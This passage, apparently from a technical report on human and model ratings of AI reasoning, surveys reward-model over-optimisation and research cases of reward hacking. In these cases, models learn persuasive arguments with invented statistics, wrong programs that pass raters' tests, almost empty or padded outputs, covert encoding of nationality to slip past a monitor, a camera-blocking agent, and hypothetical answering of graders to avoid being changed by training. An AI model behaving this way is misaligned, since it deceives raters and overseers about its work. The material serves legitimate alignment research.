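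Cotra makes a similar assumption about sandwiching. If the same tools help less capable people match more capable ones in several fields and at several levels of skill, she sees no particular reason for the tools to fail once a model becomes slightly better than the best humans. That seems reasonable for a model slightly better than the experts, but much less so for one that is far better.

Commenters on her post raised two objections that also apply to ratings. One compared the problem to a business owner hiring a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but even after centuries of practice, the two tend to write a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer would. If that is right, good tools may never fully make up for what a rater doesn't understand. The other commenter pointed out that people largely agree on how to judge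 medical advice, so doctors can serve as the standard. On a contested policy question, two panels of experts might judge the same step differently. A developer should therefore have at least two such panels work separately. If they disagree, the comparison in step 5 has no fixed standard, and ordinary raters' scores will depend on which panel the developer chose.

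## What training on the judgments does to them

Testing raters on a sample of traces shows how well they judge what the model writes today. Training then changes what the model writes, moving it towards whatever the raters approve of, including reasoning they approve by mistake. Even without training, a developer who keeps the highest-rated of many solutions will tend to keep ones that raters overrate. The rating and the true quality usually rise together at first. Over-optimisation begins when the rating keeps rising while the quality levels off or falls.

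### Why the top-rated solution disappoints

Suppose ratings correlate at 0.3 with true quality, and a developer samples 16 solutions to a problem and keeps the one with the highest rating. If ratings follow a normal curve, the highest of 16 lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average. The expected gain in true quality is much smaller:

$$0.3 \times 1.77 = 0.53 \text{ standard deviations}.$$

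The rest of the high rating is error in the solution's favour. This calculation assumes that quality is also normally distributed and rises linearly with the rating, and that the correlation of 0.3 holds among solutions to the same problem. It also assumes that the link is no weaker among top-rated solutions, which a test on ordinary solutions can't establish.

Under these assumptions, choosing by rating never does harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the case in which a rating is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. For each extra point of rating, expected quality rises by

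$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)},$$

which may be small but is always positive. Noise alone can therefore disappoint a developer, but it can't explain why quality would fall.

Quality can fall if raters badly misjudge some solutions. Suppose 1% of solutions are wrong but earn the top rating. The chance that a pool of $N$ solutions contains at least one is $1 - 0.99^N$, which is 15% for 16 solutions and 63% for 100. The last column of the table combines the two calculations, assuming that such a solution is two standard deviations worse than average.

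| Solutions sampled | Gain in quality if ratings are only noisy | Chance of a wrong solution with the top rating | Expected gain with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 4% | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 15% | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 63% | −0.99 |

With these numbers, quality peaks at about seven solutions, and a developer who samples a hundred would do better picking one at random. The second calculation assumes that the solutions are independent, that the 1% applies to every problem, and that a misleading solution always beats the others. Often, misleading solutions will be concentrated in certain problems. If a tenth of the problems have misleading solutions 10% of the time and the rest have none, the average chance of selecting a misleading solution is only 8% with 16 solutions and 10% with 100.

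An audit of 200 traces would contain about two of these misleading solutions, too few to change a correlation by more than its margin of error. They stay rare in the model's output under best-of-N selection, but in reinforcement learning, each one that earns a high reward makes the model more likely to write another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model can predict people's judgments well on the original outputs and still fail on the outputs of the model trained against it.

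### When the reward model is the weak point

Training on human judgments can fail because the reward model mispredicts what raters would approve, or because the raters approve of something bad. Gao and colleagues measured the first kind of failure. They needed far more ratings than people could supply, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. It compared pairs of responses to everyday instructions, and they trained smaller reward models on those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

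The small reward model's scores kept rising, while the large one's rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original, which measures how far the outputs have moved. The true score then followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly further optimisation reduces it. For best-of-N, the true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose that curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. More labels and larger reward models gave better true scores. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

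Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of responses didn't cure it and may have made it worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more labelling helps. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater and chose among up to 8,192 responses to each prompt. The best true score a developer could reach grew roughly as

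$$\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Taking the formula alone, without its fitted constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the best score by only about 40%. Their data barely distinguish this curve from growth in proportion to $\log M$, but both are slow.

Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this with human preferences, where the problem could be worse. In their experiments, as in the 2022 ones, the model that supplied the labels also defined the truth, so more labels brought the reward model closer to the truth. Human raters share blind spots, and a reward model trained on more of their labels would learn those blind spots more accurately.

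### When the raters are the weak point

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training can exploit the raters. People judged answers a model gave before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after reading the model's answer and its argument. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Each task had 250 questions, and nobody saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had answered it.

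| What the model trained on | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages: reward model of general user preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages: reward model of judgments on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

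Training the model hardly increased how often its answers were correct. In the second row, the raters did worse than chance after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the row, made more errors after the model was trained, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

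Training made the model better at arguing for wrong answers. Before training, its arguments for them often contradicted themselves or relied on irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent, and some contained invented statistics, which one rater gave as the reason for agreeing. The students usually checked programs with a few simple tests, and the trained model's wrong programs passed them. In one example, the original model's program failed the student's tests, although it passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model's program passed the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so the students relied even more on their tests.

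Wen and colleagues had no large set of human verdicts on programs, so they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how students checked programs. This reward correlated with the students' verdicts at .59, nearly as well as the students' verdicts correlated with each other (.63). When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model got more answers right and misled people far less often, so reinforcement learning wasn't the problem by itself. The models were small by current standards and the time limits were tight, but paid raters often have time limits too. A developer who reads a few outputs to see whether training is working can be fooled in the same way as the raters.

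### Training a model to be checkable

Training only on results can also make reasoning harder to judge, because nothing rewards the model for being readable. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained an OpenAI model on school arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

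The researchers then trained the model to write solutions that a much smaller model would judge correct. The small model's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power. In each round, the small model first learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The large model then played one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for right solutions that the small model judged correct. In the sneaky role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that the small model judged correct. The small model trained on both kinds in the next round, so it had to learn to reject wrong solutions like those it had accepted before.

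Solutions that the small model could check also became easier for people to check. In the main experiment, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments. By the last round, they judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as solutions from before training, although the model now solved substantially more problems. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax" and suggest that a second model could reduce it by rewriting the first model's working for readers. Bakker and Anwar (2026) also found that training can make traces more informative.

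The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. In one, two people split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400 square feet. The solution gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons, so each person pays $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need only three gallons and each pays $75. Every step after the division follows correctly. People caught fewer of the sneaky solutions in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected it.

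Both roles depended on knowing the right answer. In another experiment, the large model earned reward only for convincing the small one, and in each round the researchers let training run until its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the small model on the failures generally made it take longer to fool, but the same flawed pilot found no clear gain in people's ability to judge the solutions. This version still needed known answers to teach the small model which solutions were right. The researchers leave training without known answers to future work, so the method is untested on anything like a long-range policy forecast.

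### Process reward models under training

Scoring each step separately might make a reward model harder to exploit than scoring only the whole answer. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open process reward models for mathematics could be exploited. In the first check, rewording a solution or making it wordier nearly always changed its score by less than 0.1. On its own, this result would suggest that style doesn't matter.

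The researchers then trained a small language model on competition problems, using only these scores. Its solutions came to score above 0.9, though fewer than 4% of its answers were right, and the researchers attribute 43% of the rise in score to style. Training with the Skywork family of reward models produced elaborate but flawed reasoning, while training with the Qwen family produced almost empty text. Qwen's model scores a solution by its worst step, so an almost empty solution has few steps that could lower its score.

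Qwen's process reward model resisted one kind of attack but not another. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The strings raised the smallest Skywork model's score from 0.24 to 0.95, while the score from Qwen's model fell from 0.66 to 0.44. But a model trained by reinforcement learning on Qwen's scores still learned to exploit them. This was a harsh test, because the model being trained was so small that it had little chance of solving the problems. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment on easier arithmetic problems, training on process reward scores improved final answers and left the rate of trace errors about the same.

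Some exploits are easy to block once someone notices them. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model attempted its assigned problem and then added a different problem that was already solved. The reward model gave full marks, and accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero. *ScalePRM* then required exactly one answer with nothing after it. With that rule, training on process-aware scores worked better than training on known correct answers.

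*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model rewarded for writing critiques similar to human ones. When the reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. The researchers changed the reward to penalize surplus points as well. Late in training, the model began repeating the same critique. Its responses became very long, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

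These researchers could compare the scores only with final results. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can check whether the reasons themselves are right. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A model explains each decision by citing features, and the program works out which features actually forced that decision.

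The researchers trained a model on this exact score and on several faulty versions of it. One faulty version checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so the model learned to cite unnecessary ones, and one late explanation cited eight features when three mattered. The faulty score reached 0.940 while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised that score to 0.871.

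Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of failure before the full training run. They used a short pilot run and measured how often each faulty score ranked the worse of two explanations higher, and whether its errors were generous or harsh on average. At the same rate of wrong rankings, generous scores did more damage than harsh ones. This held when they repeated the experiment, although the amount of damage varied a lot. They also cite an arithmetic study in which random wrongful rejections did more harm than random wrongful approvals, so the direction of an error isn't the only thing that matters. A model can learn to create the conditions that trigger a predictable generous error, so it can gain more from that than from a random one.

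If the same holds for human raters, a developer should worry most about the flaws that raters regularly forgive. Park and colleagues' workers often let missing steps pass, so training on judgments like theirs might teach a model to leave out the steps it can't justify.

### Rewarding approval and nothing later

According to Byrnes, Holden Karnofsky defends approval in advance while accepting that a model will learn to look good and may well propose steps that seem better to people than they are. But the reward for a step never depends on what happens afterwards, so training doesn't teach the model to acquire money, influence or computer access because they will be useful later. Karnofsky thinks a habit of overselling the next step is not the kind of fault that leads to an AI out of human control. Byrnes is inclined to agree with that much.

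Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in three settings, giving ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards. The only difference was that in MONA, later rewards did not reinforce earlier steps.

In the first setting, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests and for code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

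In the second, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to encode the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. The ordinary model described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's as leaving "very little disposable income". Changing only the nationality on the form made this model's decisions much worse but had little effect on the MONA model's. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

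The third was a simple grid in which an agent pushes a block into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera to score twice, but the MONA agent did not.

Language models or programs, not human raters, supplied the approval in these experiments, and the two settings with language models had only two steps. The results are good evidence about what happens when later rewards are removed, but they don't show that people's approval would be sound enough to guide a long project. The protection also disappears if the approval depends on results. When the researchers based approval for a loan summary on what a fixed copy of the model then decided, the summaries again contained the hidden nationality.

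MONA doesn't stop a model from exploiting its reward within a single step. The model could still write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected outputs, or flatter the person approving it. The researchers suggest making each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which again depends on what people can tell from reading a proposal.

Byrnes's main reply is that a model may come to care about the longer term anyway. To predict what an auditor will approve, it has to predict how a project will turn out, because the auditor is thinking about that too. It might then develop preferences about the outcome itself, and training will reinforce them as long as they lead to steps the auditor likes. If a capable model later finds a chance to act on those preferences against the auditor's wishes, the correction may come too late.

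A model with such preferences could also protect them without an auditor noticing. It could give the answer a grader expects instead of the one it believes is right, so that training leaves it unchanged. The grader would mark the answer as right and learn nothing about what the model believed.

Approval in advance also limits a model's capability, because the model won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players took it for a blunder and later understood that it was brilliant. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, both for this reason and because they thought the risks from those systems were limited. They preferred closer monitoring.

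Byrnes expects supervision to take a great deal of work as AI advances, because an auditor might have to redo much of a project to judge its next step. Poor judgments add to the difficulty. In the grid experiment, when the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, which weakened the protection.

### What to watch during training

A developer should repeat the audit on the current model's outputs, since an old audit set contains the old model's mistakes. The sample size needed can be roughly estimated from Wen and colleagues' figures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 41% to 65% in the share of wrong answers that are approved, a developer needs about 65 wrong answers from before training and 65 from the current model. Detecting a rise from 30% to 48%, as with the programs, takes about 110 of each.

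Auditing the highest-scoring outputs helps find wrong solutions that raters rate highly. Under the assumptions of the second calculation, a random sample of 20 solutions has an 18% chance of containing a wrong one with the top rating, while a sample of 20 winners from best-of-16 selection has a 96% chance. Auditors need to be experts or have known answers to check against, because wrong solutions with top ratings have already fooled the raters.

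If ordinary raters dislike the outputs that the reward model scores highly, the reward model is wrong, and new labels on those outputs may fix it. More labels from the same raters will make the problem worse if those raters like the outputs and experts don't.

The developer should also plot ratings against results on problems held out from training. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model earned separate rewards for good habits and for right answers. By step 1,302 its total reward was still rising while its accuracy was falling, and the decline was visible only in its accuracy on held-out problems. The gap between ratings and results can widen even when nothing has gone wrong, as in the first calculation, where the rating rises by 1.77 and quality by 0.53. The developer should stop training when results level off or fall while ratings climb. For forecasts and plans without results, the developer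 can reuse the substitutes from the initial tests, such as planted errors, on the current model's traces.

Rising length and rising confidence are warning signs that a program can measure at every step of training. Either may be harmless, since a model that checks its work will write more and a more accurate model has reason to express more confidence, but a sudden rise is a reason to audit sooner. Problems can also occur without a rise in length. The padded explanations in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment had ordinary word counts, and Tiwari and colleagues' model exploited Qwen's scores by writing almost nothing. It is therefore worth counting cited reasons, repeated points and steps as well as words, and investigating a sharp change in either direction.

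## Improving the judgments or combining them with results

A developer whose raters miss too many errors can first try changing the raters' task, though the measured effects so far are mixed. In Lim and colleagues' study, smaller subproblems led to more false alarms and no more true detections. A model-written checklist did not help Recchia and colleagues' freelancers. Park and colleagues found that defining the error types helped a model judge, but they did not test the definitions on people.

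Developers can also ask raters to give their reasons as separate points, each tied to something in the text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, argue that this adds little work for raters who already explain their verdicts, and they cite earlier research that found raters were more careful when they had to give reasons. But it can mean discarding a lot of data. Three people annotated each of 350 creative-writing examples in this way, and the researchers kept only the 207 on which the annotators agreed.

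### Reviewing a model's list of flaws

Checking whether a suspected flaw is real is usually easier than finding it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* to speed up expert grading of model-written proofs. Experts scored a proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. As the proofs got harder to grade, the researchers had a verifier model write several analyses of each proof and showed the experts the possible flaws it had listed.

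At first, the verifier's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is its score for the proof and $s$ is the experts' score, so it could earn full reward by marking a bad proof down for a flaw that wasn't there. The researchers had experts grade the verifier's analyses, trained a second model (the meta-verifier) to predict those grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted grade. The average quality of the analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But some of the rise may be over-optimisation, because the verifier was trained to increase the meta-verifier's scores.

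Shao and colleagues don't report how many more errors the experts caught with this help, or how many sound proofs they wrongly marked down. A hypothetical example shows why a developer should measure both. Suppose one analysis has a 30% chance of finding a given flaw and a 5% chance of inventing one in a sound proof. Eight independent analyses would find the real flaw 94% of the time, but for 34% of sound proofs they would also raise at least one false alarm, which the expert would have to recognise as false. If the model cannot detect a fifth of all flaws and has a 30% chance of finding each of the others, eight analyses would find only 75% of flaws, and no number of analyses could find more than 80%.

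People and models probably share some blind spots, since both did worst on missing steps in Park and colleagues' experiment. A rater who sees a model's list of suspected flaws may also look less carefully for others. The developer can test for this by giving the audit set to two groups of raters and showing the list to only one. The model that wrote a proof is a particularly poor choice for helping raters check it. When Shao and colleagues asked a model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

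In the last two rounds of training, the researchers stopped using human labels. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and a reported flaw counted only if most of the meta-verifier's assessments confirmed it. A proof got full marks if no analysis contained a confirmed flaw. The researchers report that these labels matched expert judgments well, but again give no figures. Experts who read the final model's proofs judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so the method works for contest mathematics. But a proof also gets full marks if its only flaws are ones the verifier can't detect, and training will reinforce those flaws.

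### Labels computed from results

When the right answer is known, a developer can label steps without raters. In Monte Carlo labelling, a model continues the solution $N$ times from the step being labelled, and $K$ of those continuations reach the right answer. The soft label is the fraction $K/N$. The hard label is "correct" if at least one continuation succeeds and "incorrect" otherwise. The table shows both labels for three steps, each continued eight times. The success rates for the last two steps are invented.

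| Step | Is it correct? | Chance that a continuation succeeds | Average soft label | Chance of the hard label "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are 2 days in a day", so Tyrion uses twelve masks | No | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| A sound first step in an easy problem | Yes | 90% | 0.90 | Almost 100% |
| A sound first step in a very hard problem | Yes | 5% | 0.05 | 34% |

The wrong step gets the best label because the answer is already twelve. The sound step in the hard problem is usually labeled "incorrect" because the model can't finish solving it. A wrong step can also get a good label if the model later corrects the mistake. Sampling more continuations doesn't fix this, because it only makes the estimated chance of success more precise. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that hard labels from seven models matched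 human step labels only 61–67% of the time.

Monte Carlo labeling has a small cost per step. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports using about 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors to label nearly a million steps, with eight continuations per step. If an hour costs two dollars, that is about five cents a step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a way to find the first mistake with fewer tests. The developer tests the middle of the solution, looks in the second half if any continuation succeeds and in the first half if none does, and repeats this on the chosen half. A 16-step solution needs about four tests instead of sixteen. The search goes wrong if the model can recover from the mistake, because continuations that start after the mistake can still reach the right answer.

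Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained the same small model on three kinds of step label. They then tested how well each version located mistakes in Zheng and colleagues' expert-labelled solutions, and how often it chose a right answer from eight solutions. The score for locating mistakes, F1, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

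where $a$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the reward model finds the first mistake and $b$ is the share of sound solutions it accepts. A reward model that accepts everything therefore scores zero.

| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Locating mistakes (F1) | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Another language model's verdicts | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
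| Human raters (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The reward model trained on human labels was the best at locating mistakes, even with less than a third of the data, but the worst at choosing right answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-N selection counts only final answers, so a reward model loses points when it correctly rejects a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step. A Monte Carlo label estimates the chance of a right answer, which is what the selection test measures. But the differences in the last column are tiny, and majority voting beat all three reward models with 66.2%.

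Human labels have a much larger advantage in locating mistakes, but the comparison may exaggerate it because the human labels came with different problems and solutions, and the test used human labels as the truth. The first two rows are a fairer comparison because they share problems and solutions, and there too, labels made by judging each step directly did better than those computed from results. On school arithmetic alone, Monte Carlo labels beat human ones (74.0 against 68.2), so a developer with easy problems may not need raters.

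Zhang and colleagues got better results by combining the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if Monte Carlo labelling and the model judge placed the first mistake at the same point. This left about 40% of the data. A reward model of the same size, trained on a larger dataset built this way, scored 73.5 for locating mistakes and beat majority voting by 1.4 points. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general model that they prompted to find the first mistake, scored 87.9. A developer should therefore try a strong general model as a judge before paying to train a specialized one.

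### Noisy and uncertain labels

In 2026, Xie and colleagues tried to improve Monte Carlo labels with two corrections. First, a language model read each successful continuation and disregarded any that openly corrected the step being tested. With the larger of two judges, this raised agreement with human labels to 67–71%. Then, during training, the reward model re-scored every step and replaced labels that differed sharply from its own predictions with those predictions. F1 for locating mistakes rose from 30.4 with the raw labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after the second, about what Zhang and colleagues got from human labels. When the reward model was used to choose among eight solutions, the result was 75.9%, compared with 75.8% for majority voting. The second correction is risky because a reward model that is wrong with high confidence will replace good labels with bad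 ones.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a reward model to predict how far to trust each of its scores. It outputs an expected chance of success $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which together give the score's standard deviation:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

Two steps can both score 0.8 but have different standard deviations, such as $\sigma = 0.20$ when $\kappa = 3$ and $\sigma = 0.05$ when $\kappa = 63$. Marking down solutions with many uncertain steps improved best-of-16 selection by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points on mathematics problems with images, depending on the model. Developers can also use $\sigma$ to decide when to stop sampling, which reduced the text the model had to generate by up to a third. But $\sigma$ measures uncertainty about the chance of success, so a reward model could predict with very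 little uncertainty that Tyrion's solution will reach twelve even if the solution is wrong about the number of days in a day.

A developer with neither human labels nor known answers can use a language model's own judgments of which steps are correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes a reward model trained on the probabilities that a language model gives to the marks "correct" and "incorrect" after each step. Models trained on its scores still exploited them, but less often and less severely than models trained on scores from a reward model that had learned from known step labels. This method costs little, but the reward model will tend to miss mistakes that the original language model can't detect.

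### Using results alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best-known case for doing without step labels. For reasoning tasks, rules checked the model's final answer and its format. The model learned to check its own work and reconsider without human labels for these behaviors. The DeepSeek team concluded that hard questions, a reliable check and enough computing power matter more than large-scale human annotation.

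*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the team tried process reward models early in the project but gave them up because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning, it was hard to judge whether a step was correct, and a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs retraining. The reward hacking is consistent with the experiments on over-optimisation. But these are one team's reasons for abandoning an early attempt, not a controlled comparison. The first two reasons are also weaker in competition mathematics, where screened raters had already labelled steps well enough to train a useful reward model.

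Results-only training also needs a dependable way to check results, and *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task that lacks one. For such tasks, the team used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Ten months later, Shao and colleagues, also at DeepSeek, argued that final answers are not enough even in mathematics, because models trained on them still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted proofs with obvious flaws. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers a conjecture about why. If only the final answer counts, a model does better by guessing an answer and checking that it fits than by giving up, and a correct guess earns the same reward as a derivation.

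### When results could replace step labels

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions, results carry nearly as much information as step labels. Take $n$ solutions with $H$ steps each. Every step has a true reward, but the developer sees only each solution's total. From a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible reward functions, the developer picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals, then uses it to predict the average total that some new model would earn. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the prediction is wrong by no more than a constant times

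$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $C$ measures how well the old solutions cover what the new model does. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and steps, of the new model's chance of reaching that situation and taking that step to the old model's chance of doing so. Under this bound, halving the error takes four times as many solutions, and doubling the length of the solutions may take eight times as many. Learning from step labels also takes data in proportion to $C$, so by this measure step labels save at most a factor that grows as a power of $H$, not exponentially.

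The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The developer collected the solutions beforehand.
- The total is exactly the sum of the step rewards.
- The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward function.
- The old solutions cover the new model's behaviour, so that $C$ is not huge.

The last assumption is hard to satisfy with language models. The "situation" at each step is the whole text so far, so $C$ becomes a ratio between the probabilities that the new and old models give to whole solutions. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that choose one token at a time. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to write each of the 20 steps in some solution, $C$ is at least $2^{20}$, or about a million.

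Trace errors violate the second assumption. Tyrion's solution gets full marks under an answer key, so the total doesn't reflect the bad step, and no amount of data will reveal it. The theorem is therefore a good argument for developers who care only about results, but not for those who also want sound reasoning. But the theorem compares results with perfect step labels. Real raters make mistakes, which strengthens the case for results wherever a program can check them.

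Jia and colleagues also show that Monte Carlo labels can be bad rewards even when they are accurate. Suppose a problem takes two steps and the model starts with a 50% chance of solving it. A safe first step raises the chance to 90%, where it stays. A bold first step lowers it to 20%, because the model usually gets the next step wrong, but a correct second step raises it to 100%. If each step is rewarded with the chance of success after it, the safe route earns 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and the bold route earns 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2, so training would favour the route that succeeds less often. If each step is rewarded with the change in that chance, the safe route earns 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 and the bold route earns −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5, so training would favour the bold route. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the change always leads to the best policy if the estimates are accurate. A developer who trains on Monte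 Carlo labels should therefore reward each step for how much it improves the chance of success.

### Rewarding the right verdict for the right reasons

Developers can combine results with human reasoning, as Wang and colleagues did to train a judge, a reward model that compares two responses, lists its reasons and then picks the better one. Their data included human experts' reasons for their own verdicts. A language model split these into separate points and counted how many appeared in the judge's list, matching each of the judge's reasons to at most one human reason.

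Judges that reach the same verdict can have very different reasons. In one case, a user asked for adverts of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human expert preferred the second response, partly because the first was too long and didn't name the product. OpenAI's o3 counted the characters, noticed the missing name and matched three of the expert's four points. The smaller o3-mini chose the same response but matched none of the expert's points. It praised the emojis and took the response's own heading, "Under 100 Characters", as a point in its favour.

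The researchers rewarded the judge with a product:

$$R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{verdict}}.$$

$R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 if the judge's verdict matches the human one and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{reasons}}$ is higher when the judge lists more of the human reasons and puts them nearer the top. Suppose the expert gave four reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The first reason adds 1, because every reason up to that point matches, and the third adds 2/3, because two of the first three match. Dividing the sum by the expert's four reasons gives (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the matches came third and fifth, the score would be (1/3 + 2/5)/4, or about 0.18.

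The table compares this with training on verdicts alone. The first three rows are for the larger of two judges, and the last two are for language models trained on that judge's scores.

| Measure | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on JudgeBench (difficult knowledge and reasoning) | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Accuracy on RM-Bench (subtle differences and misleading style) | 84.9% | 87.1% |
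| Human reasons matched (25.1% before training) | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Creative writing by a model trained on the judge's scores | 62.0% | 69.1% |
| Hard prompts, same model | 19.1% | 21.2% |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, but fell to almost zero with the combined reward. Training on reasons alone failed because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. The improvement carried over only weakly to new material. On creative writing, the share of human reasons that the judge matched rose from 23.9% to 25.3%. The gain on hard prompts is within the margin of error.

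The "result" in this experiment was a human preference, so the combined reward can't correct a mistake that appears in both the experts' reasons and their verdicts. The method also needs experts to write reasons for every example. Wang and colleagues found that even the best models matched only about 40% of the human reasons, and they expect to need human annotation for the foreseeable future. That figure may understate the models' ability, because the models could list only five reasons while the experts gave up to seven, and a good reason that no expert mentioned earned no credit.

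Rewarding good reasoning matters most when there are few possible results. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that models often chose the better of two responses for bad reasons, but rarely solved competition problems by invalid reasoning. Guessing between two responses is right half the time, while few wrong methods lead to the right number. However, Zheng and colleagues found many right answers with wrong steps on harder problems and with older models. A yes-or-no forecast is more like the choice between two responses, so its result alone is weak evidence of good reasoning.

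Multiplying the score for reasoning by the score for the result also helps a developer who doesn't trust the raters. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer gets no reward, whereas it would get some if the scores were added. Lenient raters therefore do limited harm, because in the worst case they approve everything and the developer is back to training on results. Harsh raters do more harm because they take reward away from right answers. Multiplying requires a result for every example, so it can't help with questions whose results never become known.

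### Letting a machine check the steps

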